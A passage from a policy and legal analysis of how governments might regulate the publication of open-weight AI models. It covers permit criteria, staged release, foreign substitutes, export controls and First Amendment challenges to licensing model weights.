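The simplest compromise would be to tell permit panels to consider which models people can already download. Congress could add this to the considerations in RAAIA's section 8(k). But if it were only one factor among many, a model equivalent to one already public would still do badly on the five criteria about control, and the panel might refuse it a permit.

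The marginal-risk factor would have more effect if the panel considered it first. If a developer proved that its model was no more dangerous, no cheaper and no easier to use than one already public, the panel could skip the criteria about control. All other high-tier models would go through the full process.

This would make the law less predictable. A company plans a training run long before it knows what competitors will publish, so it could not tell which process its model would face. Panels would also need to compare models separately for hacking, biology and other dangers, which would be difficult in the 60 days that RAAIA allows. The change also would not affect the virus model, whose developer never has to apply.

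### A limit that moves with the best open model

Congress could also let developers publish any model that is no more capable than the best open model, and require a permit for anything better. Larsen planned to raise his threshold in this way as open models improved, and a US export rule of January 2025 used a similar comparison for closed weights. A developer could check the limit itself by testing its model against the best open one.

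The limit would have to be set separately for each danger. Otherwise a developer could publish a model that was no better overall than the best open model but much better at breaking into computers.

If the limit depends on which models are already public, the main drawback is that the regulator loses control over the total risk. Copies of a published model remain in circulation, so the limit would rise but almost never fall, and one reckless release anywhere in the world would raise it for everyone. A regulator could reduce this problem by counting a model toward the limit only after it had been public for six months, which would give defenders time to study it and prepare. During those months, however, the regulator would be restricting models that add little to what people can already download.

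### A cap on accumulated risk

A cap on the total risk that all releases may add over some period would deal directly with the problem of many small increases.

But dividing up the total would be hard because the risks of similar models overlap. Suppose that model A or model B alone would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.4 percentage points, but both together would raise it by only 0.5, since many of the same criminals would use either. Whichever was released first would use up 0.4 points of the allowance, and the other only 0.1. If only 0.3 points remained, the regulator would have to refuse both, although it could have approved either one if the other were already public.

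The regulator would also need far more precise measurements than any available. Even the laboratory trial of biology novices was far too small to detect a change of a few tenths of a percentage point. A workable cap would probably have to limit models' abilities instead, for example by forbidding any open model that can complete a certain kind of attack. Such a cap would be easier to apply, but it would be another tier rule.

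A cap would block some useful releases late in the period, even if each would add very little risk. It would also be unfair to law-abiding developers if releases from outside the regulator's jurisdiction used up the allowance.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and gathers evidence before each one. It might first let experts retrain and attack the model, then offer it to selected partners, then to the public as a service, then lend the weights to vetted laboratories, and finally publish them. The developer or a regulator could stop the process at any point before publication.

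RAAIA's deployment permits would suit a staged release, since a developer could apply again each time it widened access. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for evaluation would allow the first stage.

Staging a release can greatly reduce the risk it adds. Suppose a model is six months ahead of any open model today. If its developer spends those six months on the stages before weight release, other developers may have published equally capable models by the time it releases the weights.

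Staging a release substantially lowers the marginal risk of publishing the weights only if another developer publishes an equally capable model first. If every developer staged its releases, no such model would become public in the meantime, and publishing the weights would add almost as much risk as it would have without staging. The delay would still give defenders time to prepare.

Evidence from the early stages is also limited. Offering a model as a public service shows how people try to misuse it and how often its filters stop them, but not what someone could do after retraining the weights. Experts would have to test that. Lending the weights to laboratories would provide more evidence, but any laboratory could leak them.

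Under staged release, users wait longer and don't get the independence that makes open weights attractive until the last step. Staged release would be especially hard on a small developer with no hosted service, because it would have to build one or pay another company to run one just to get through the stages. A regulator could let such developers skip the public hosted service if they paid for additional testing by experts.

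### The antitrust safe harbor

The proposals above would restrict developers, but the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Gupta, Fuller and Speer, October 23, 2026) proposes an incentive for them to publish. AI companies that meet certain conditions would get a safe harbor, or legal protection, from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The safe harbor would not protect them from lawsuits over harm that their open models cause.

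The leading companies have asked Congress for antitrust protection to work together on security threats, including attempts to copy their models' behavior by training on the models' answers. Lawfare described a related problem in safety research. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only released ones, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention.

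In return for the protection, a company would commit to publishing the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and hard to plan around. Regular releases would also let many hosting companies compete to run the same American model, which would keep prices low.

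The plan could satisfy both sides fairly well if companies mainly published older models, because by then they would know more about the risks and an equal model might already be public. The outcome would also depend on the evaluators' standard. If they considered only how dangerous a model was, they might reject one that added nothing to what people could already download, but if they considered only the risk it added, they might approve a long series of small increases.

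Congress would also have to decide what happens when a model fails its evaluation. A company that kept its antitrust protection anyway would have little reason to make its models safe enough to publish, while one that stood to lose it would have a strong reason to press the evaluators for a pass. Letting the company publish a weaker model that does pass might avoid both problems, but only if the law specified how capable the substitute must be.

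The public would lose some protection against collusion, because companies allowed to discuss security threats could also find ways to limit competition. The arrangement would also be voluntary, so it could not stop a company that declined to take part from publishing a dangerous model, and a country that adopted it would still need another rule for the releases it wanted to prevent.

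## Foreign models, hosting sites and export controls

A permit, cap or staged-release requirement binds only developers within the regulator's jurisdiction. An American restriction might stop Amazon or Meta from publishing a model while people continue to download an equally capable one from Moonshot in China.

### Where the leading open models come from

At the start of December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba also published strong ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was somewhat behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in Raschka's comparison. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese labs "the global default" for open weights, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls their models "unavoidable".

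Americans use these models a good deal, though it is hard to say how much. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), an opinion piece from Chinese state media, reports that open-weight models handled 54% of the text passing through Vercel's AI Gateway on August 25, and attributes the rise in their share mainly to several Chinese models. Vercel's customers are software developers, who probably try new models sooner than most businesses do.

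In a joint investigation with the House committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. It also found that foreign models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from.

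### The substitution argument

If an equally capable foreign model stays available, a ban on publishing the domestic model removes little risk and mainly moves law-abiding users to the foreign one. This is the marginal-risk argument with a foreign model as the baseline.

Hedlin thinks it would be a "big mistake" for the United States to prohibit open-weight models and leave the market to China. He doubts that American companies could win back users who switched to Chinese models by offering closed models, which are often more expensive and less flexible. Switching could also make users less secure. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to hijack or to prompt into breaking their safety rules.

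How much damage a ban prevents depends on how soon a foreign developer publishes an equal model. Suppose that publishing an American model would add $10 million a month in damage, and that a Chinese company will publish an equal model in four months. A ban would prevent about $40 million in damage over those four months and almost nothing after that. If the Chinese model were already public, the ban would prevent almost nothing.

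On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to export two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam explains that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Lawfare reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders.

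Z.ai was clearly ready to profit from an American restriction. But its release of GLM-5.2 does not show that customers switched, and the company must have been preparing the release before the order. GLM-5.2 was also an imperfect substitute, since it only matched a closed model from February at hacking.

### How well the replies hold up

Supporters of a domestic rule can reply that the strongest models are still American. Publishing one would give people capabilities that no Chinese open model offers, so a rule against it would reduce risk for as long as the American lead lasted.

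The House Homeland Security Committee disputes part of this, saying Americans can no longer assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. It points out that GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview only five months after Anthropic judged that model too dangerous for general release. Five months is close to six, so the change is smaller than the committee's wording suggests. A bigger weakness in the reply is that the leading American labs show little sign of publishing their best models, so for now the rule would mostly forbid something they have no plans to do. According to the Manhattan Institute, they do not even publish their older models.

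A second reply is that Chinese developers depend on American ones, so the supply of substitutes is not guaranteed. The committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities, a practice called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also told Congress that Chinese firms distill closed American models (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Dagher (2026) adds in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms sell training data to Chinese labs.

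If this dependence is as deep as the committee believes, Washington could slow the development of the Chinese models by cutting off the data and the answers. Restricting the publication of weights would not cut off either, because the answers come from closed models that companies offer as services. Such a restriction would matter more if Chinese developers still built on American open models, but Stanford HAI describes that reliance as short-lived.

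The third reply is that a government can more convincingly ask other countries to restrict dangerous open models if it restricts its own. Hedlin, however, wants the United States to have frontier open models so that it and China would be giving up something comparable in a safety agreement. If the United States had none, China might see a proposed agreement as an attempt to cripple its industry. On this reasoning, safety conditions on American open models would help negotiations more than a ban would.

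A few signs suggest that Chinese developers and officials might accept limits. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, DeepSeek promised not to publish a frontier model without an adequate margin of safety, and the House committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Beijing's motive may be commercial or strategic rather than safety. But if it did restrict access, foreign users would have only the copies they already had, and the substitution argument would weaken with each new American model.

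### Where a government could act

The United States can order American developers not to publish model weights, but it cannot give that order to a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. It can restrict what Chinese developers buy from American companies. Z.ai, which the House committee calls Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American suppliers generally need a license to sell to it. The listing may have made GLM-5.3 harder or more expensive to train, but it does not restrict what Z.ai publishes, and the company released the model's weights.

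The **hosting site** is easier for the US government to control. Hugging Face is an American company, and the government could order it to take down a foreign model. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a commentator's newsletter, argues that Washington cannot impose its access limits on weights that are already on Hugging Face. That is true of the copies people have downloaded, but the government could still have the page removed. Few people would have the file if the site removed it within an hour, but thousands might have it after a month.

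A law could instead require American sites to check very capable models before making them public. This would give American officials one of their few chances to examine a foreign model before Americans could easily download it. A Chinese developer could avoid the check by posting the weights on a Chinese site, which would inconvenience casual users more than determined ones.

**Cloud providers** have more influence over the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, so most users have to rent computing power or pay a company that hosts the model.

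Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms such as Together AI can host a Chinese open model and sell access to it. People's Daily Online ran a headline about American cloud companies negotiating to host Kimi K3 for a share of the revenue. A company that hosts a model has some of the control that the developer gave up by publishing it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls and recommends that policymakers look to the firms that provide access to models.

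A provider that only rents out servers sees much less of what its customers do with them. An American rule also would not bind cloud companies in countries that declined to cooperate, and a model small enough to run on a laptop does not need a cloud provider.

Finally, the government could bar some **commercial users**, such as banks or federal contractors, from using certain foreign models, or require them to disclose which models they use. Most businesses would probably obey. The House committee compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it. Early rules could prevent a similar expense for AI, although the committee expects models to be much harder to trace than equipment.

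Rules on which models businesses may use address dependence on China and the safety of companies' data, but they do not stop attackers. In the autumn of 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Restricting which models the banks could use would not have prevented this. RAAIA's permit requirement for holding weights would also apply to foreign models, but would be no easier to enforce.

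### The January 2025 export rule

Export controls usually require a company to get a license before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". The rule the United States wrote for model weights did not cover published ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination. The bureau reasoned that sending weights abroad, even to an ally, made it more likely that someone would steal them or divert them to a hostile country.

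According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control began at 10²⁶ operations and did not apply to open-weight models, or to closed models less powerful than the most advanced open one. The summary also describes an exception that let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export to most places without applying for a license. The table applies these rules to four invented models.

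| Model | Did the control cover its weights? |
|---|---|
| Closed, 5 × 10²⁵ operations | No, because it is below the threshold |
| Closed, 3 × 10²⁶ operations, stronger than the best open model | Yes, though an exception might remove the need to apply |
| Closed, 3 × 10²⁶ operations, weaker than the best open model | No, because people abroad can already download a better one |
| Open-weight, 3 × 10²⁶ operations | No, because its weights are public |

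Exempting closed models that are weaker than the best open model puts a marginal-risk test into a binding rule. This is sensible, because a foreign government has little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. But like any limit tied to the best open model, the control would cover fewer models each time a better open model was released.

The exclusion of published weights is harder to defend. A company that needed a license to send its weights to one foreign laboratory could have avoided the requirement by publishing them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, takes its title from this gap. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason for the exclusion, that nobody can contain weights after publication. This explains why the bureau would not try to control existing copies, but not why it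 would leave the first publication of a new model uncontrolled.

In the guidance that came with its *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security also told cloud companies to consider it a warning sign if they were helping to train a controlled model for a company headquartered in certain countries. The warning concerned training, so it would not have affected a customer who rented servers to run a model that was already public.

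Companies never had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date for most of its provisions, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. More than a year later, Tech Policy Press still described the control on weights as "currently not enforced".

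Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June 2026 order to Anthropic as an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. The Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Posting weights for download is more clearly an export, because the file itself leaves the country.

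A similar letter to a company about to publish its weights could therefore work as a ban, with no new law from Congress, because the company could not post the weights publicly without also giving them to foreigners. The company might argue that export law does not apply to published material, but a court would have to decide whether that protects a company that has not yet published. Just Security warned that export controls on open models would force developers to check users' identities, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

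Some officials have also suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. American export controls could deny Chinese developers chips, data and services, but the government would need a different kind of rule to stop Americans from downloading the finished models.

### Promoting American open models

Some members of Congress would respond to Chinese competition by encouraging American companies to publish more. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Legis1 lists as H.R. 10152, passed a House subcommittee on September 1, 2026. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), a Colorado Republican, says it would direct the Commerce Department to find out what discourages people from using American open models and to work with companies to remove those barriers.

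The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including weak safeguards and help with biological or chemical weapons, and publish a comparison with American models. The bill would not ban foreign models. Global Times accused the bill of "blatant double standards" for promoting American models while publicizing the risks of foreign ones. The complaint has some merit on safety grounds, because an American open model could be just as useful to an attacker, and the risk assessments Evans describes cover only foreign models.

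The bill still had to pass the full committee, and its prospects were uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Hedlin proposes a more expensive version of the same policy. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met set standards for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. He also proposes that federal agencies favor secure American open models when they need to customize a model or run it themselves. Criminals could still download Chinese models, but other users would have a safer alternative. The payments would also give the government some influence, without a permit system, over what American companies publish, but only if those companies wanted the money.

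## The free-speech objection to licensing weights

Any American restriction on publishing weights might also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, because posting weights online is a kind of publishing and American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. A permit to build a nuclear reactor doesn't raise this question, because building a reactor doesn't communicate anything.

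No court has decided whether weights are speech. The closest case concerned a chatbot's answers. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons 2026) reports that the court was "not prepared" at an early stage to hold that the answers were speech, and that the parties settled before it had to decide.

### The code cases and prior restraint

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it. The department refused permission for both his paper describing the method and the source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts the court case that followed. A district court held that the paper and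 the source code were both speech. On appeal, a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed about the source code, because cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel thought the code was still protected even though it could also run on a computer.

That opinion has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with a larger group of judges, and the government settled before they ruled. But other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also about encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit said the same of a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, but it upheld an order against distributing the program because the order was aimed at what the code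 did. A court could therefore accept that weights are speech and still uphold a restriction on publishing them.

If weights are speech, requiring a permit to publish them is a prior restraint, because it stops people from publishing until an official agrees. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional and prefer to let people publish and face any penalty afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the government can justify the most serious prior restraints only by showing a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

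The preference for punishing speech after publication, rather than blocking it beforehand, works poorly for model weights because punishing the developer doesn't remove the copies already in circulation. The permanence of those copies would help the government show that a threat is irreparable. The government would have more trouble showing that the threat is immediate if its only evidence were test results and criminals might need months to make use of the model.

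Civil-liberties groups and opponents of regulation have both made this argument. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to NTIA warning that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", and Rozenshtein was responding to that comment. The Abundance Institute told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models.

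### Why weights may be a tool

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) point out in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that weights, unlike source code, are not written by people and can't be read by them. A training program produces the numbers, and experts need months of work to begin to interpret them. To decide whether conduct counts as expression, the Supreme Court looks for an intention to convey a particular message and a good chance that the audience will understand it. A list of a trillion numbers would usually meet neither condition.

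A developer could reply that publishing weights is the best way to show other researchers how a model works. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, almost any object or action would count as speech, because everything conveys information about itself.

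Among the older cases, the closest comparison to weights is object code, the ones and zeros that a computer produces from source code in order to run it. Mark and Scher say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, and they would treat weights the same way. Rozenshtein more cautiously says the panel did not rule on object code, although the district court had called it protected. The comparison is good, but it has less precedent behind it than Mark and Scher suggest.

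Users may have free-speech rights even if developers do not. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because the file on the disc is unreadable. He thinks this rarely helps open developers, since most people use AI through a hosted service and don't need the weights. This reasoning is weaker when nobody offers the model as a service, or when a user's confidential data cannot be sent to an outside service.

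Critics of California's SB 1047 also argued that a model's answers are protected speech. That argument applies when a panel refuses a permit because a model can explain how to grow a virus, since the panel is objecting to text. Salib and colleagues reply that a chatbot's answers are generally not the expression of its developer or user, and that courts already allow limits on some very dangerous speech. Mark and Scher are less sure that the answers are neither's expression, and expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create. The government's position is easier to defend when the danger is hacking, because breaking into a computer is an act, even if the model produces text in the process.

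If a court found that weights are partly expressive but that the rule was aimed at their function, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. Salib and colleagues expected SB 1047 to pass this test.

Marginal risk would matter to a free-speech challenge even if the licensing law never mentioned it. Preventing cyberattacks is plainly an important interest, but a developer refused a permit for a model no more dangerous than GLM-5.3 could argue that the refusal would prevent hardly any attacks.

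On balance, the argument that weights are mainly a tool seems stronger, but a careful legislature would not rely on it. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Mark and Scher's paper is more optimistic, but it came out of a project at MIRI, which favors strict limits on AI. On its page for the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), MIRI calls the analysis a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise.

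### Building protections into a license

On October 28, 2026, Vagle proposed that any regime that licenses model weights should include First Amendment protections, so that Congress can legislate before the courts decide whether weights are speech. If Congress leaves the protections out and a court later decides that weights are speech, the permit system could collapse just when the government needs it.

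Courts have already defined such protections for other kinds of license. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to stop a film, to go to court and prove its case. The court then had to rule promptly. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned permits for large events in public parks. The Court required standards clear enough for a judge to check the officials' decision, but not all of *Freedman*'s steps, because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say.

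Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a permit for releasing a model as an administrative restraint of this general kind, and to allow it if the procedure is sound. They worry more about laws that would classify AI research as secret, because research papers count as speech on almost any view.

A licensing regulator that must decide quickly and prove its case will sometimes have to approve a model whose danger is uncertain, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published.

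### RAAIA's review procedure

When the Center for AI Policy announced RAAIA in April 2024, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz replied that people at Cato say this sort of thing about every bill. He wanted critics to distinguish bills that courts would strike down from those that are merely doubtful, preferably with probabilities, and complained that "we only have people who cry wolf all the time". He conceded that such critics often point to real problems.

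This is a fair complaint about Duffield's tone, but it doesn't answer Duffield's argument. Requiring a permit to publish weights is a restraint before publication, so Duffield is right if weights are speech and the procedure is inadequate. The table compares RAAIA's procedure with the protections in the two Supreme Court cases.

| Protection | What RAAIA provides | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Scoring rules that the agency would write later, with no pass mark in the bill | Probably not |
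| A quick decision | 60 days, though the bill anticipates that the agency may lack the capacity to meet this | Possibly |
| Prompt review by a court | An appeal within the agency, then a lawsuit | Possibly |
| Burden on the government | The applicant must satisfy the panel, and must sue if it disagrees with the result | No, if *Freedman* applies in full |

Sixty days would be far too long to delay a newspaper article, but it is not long for testing a frontier model, which is usually still useful two months later. The bigger risk is that the agency will miss the deadline. Congress could require it to ask a judge for more time, which would be safer than automatically approving a model because officials were busy.

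Choosing each panel's three officials at random makes it harder for the agency's head to send an unpopular company to a hostile panel. But the head appoints all the officials in the pool, and two panels could score the same application differently. The appeal board could correct some of these differences because it can consider an application afresh, although an appeal adds another stage before the company reaches a court.

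The open-ended scoring is the most serious weakness. Panels would consider the applicant's reputation as well as its plans. Mowshowitz worried that a company could lose its permit because it had annoyed the government, and gave Elon Musk as a possible victim. If a developer's chief executive criticized the president and the panel then marked the company down for its reputation, a judge would struggle to tell a safety decision from a punishment for speech. Courts demand clear standards to prevent this, so Mowshowitz's reading of the bill supports Duffield better than Duffield's statement did.

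RAAIA's limits on a court's power to overturn stricter rules are also a problem. A judge could still strike down a rule that violated the First Amendment, on the ground that no agency has authority to violate the Constitution. But a law that might restrict speech should not shift the burden of proof toward the challenger, as RAAIA does by demanding clear and convincing evidence.

Congress could fix most of these problems without abandoning permits. It could drop reputation from the criteria, specify which test results justify a refusal, and require the government to defend each refusal before a judge within a fixed time. Open developers would still face the criteria about control over the model, which are hard to meet but at least concern safety.

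### The severability clause

A severability clause tells courts what to do with the rest of a law if part of it is unconstitutional. RAAIA's clause warns that even a short interruption in enforcement "could allow for catastrophic harm". The rest of the law would stay in force, except where keeping it would work against the goal of reducing major security risks. Rather than strike out a part and leave the law ineffective, courts "should amend that portion" to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution permits.

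Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic of the bill, read this clause as almost claiming that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. That reading is unfair, because the clause expressly keeps courts within constitutional limits. Mowshowitz disliked the clause at first but came to think it was good law. He noted that its second part is weaker than a standard severability clause, since it allows a court to strike down more of the law if keeping the rest would make things worse.

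The instruction to amend is the doubtful part, because American judges usually interpret laws or strike them down and leave the rewriting to legislators. They have made exceptions, as in 1971, when the Supreme Court read deadlines into a customs law on obscene imports to save it. A court might likewise add a deadline for permit decisions, but it could hardly invent a pass mark or decide how much each of RAAIA's criteria should count.

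A court might instead strike down only the weights permit. Anyone publishing a high-concern model would then still need a deployment permit, which has the same open-ended scoring and would probably be struck down on the same grounds. If the court struck down both permits, but only for published weights, the strictest rules would still apply to hosted services but not to the releases that are hardest to control. Under the clause, a judge would then have to decide whether the country would be safer with less of the law in force, a question most judges would rather leave to Congress.

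### Bans, permits and emergency orders

A flat ban such as the one Gladstone AI suggested avoids the problem of discretion, because no official decides who may publish. But it covers too much, since a ban above a computing-power threshold would block harmless models along with dangerous ones. The government would have to explain why it could not tell them apart by testing. Salib and colleagues defended SB 1047 partly because it restricted only developers who could not show that a model was reasonably safe. They thought a regulator that rejected every safety certificate without reading it would probably lose in court.

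A discretionary permit system restricts less than a ban because officials can approve harmless models, but they can also abuse that discretion. The free-speech objection is therefore strongest against a permit system with vague criteria, and much weaker against one with published tests and quick review by a judge.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would look the most like traditional censorship, because it would forbid a particular company to publish a particular model. It would probably still be the easiest of the three to defend if the evidence were good, because it would be temporary and would require an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer with a constitutional claim could challenge even a provisional order in court. The main doubt is whether "adequate evidence", the standard at the hearing, is demanding enough to justify stopping speech.

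Some rules mostly avoid the free-speech objection. Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, expects the First Amendment to place real limits on AI regulation, and prefers rules for frontier companies to rules for individual models. A yearly audit of a company's security is hard to call censorship, but it also leaves the company free to publish its weights. American export rules go further by exempting software that is already widely available, an exception that broadly reflects First Amendment values, according to Harvard Law Review.

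The Trump administration's current practice would fare poorly if judged on whether its standards are clear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...*, reported in October that the government had not released its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covers. A developer that complies with an informal request might also have trouble suing, because it would have no formal refusal to challenge.
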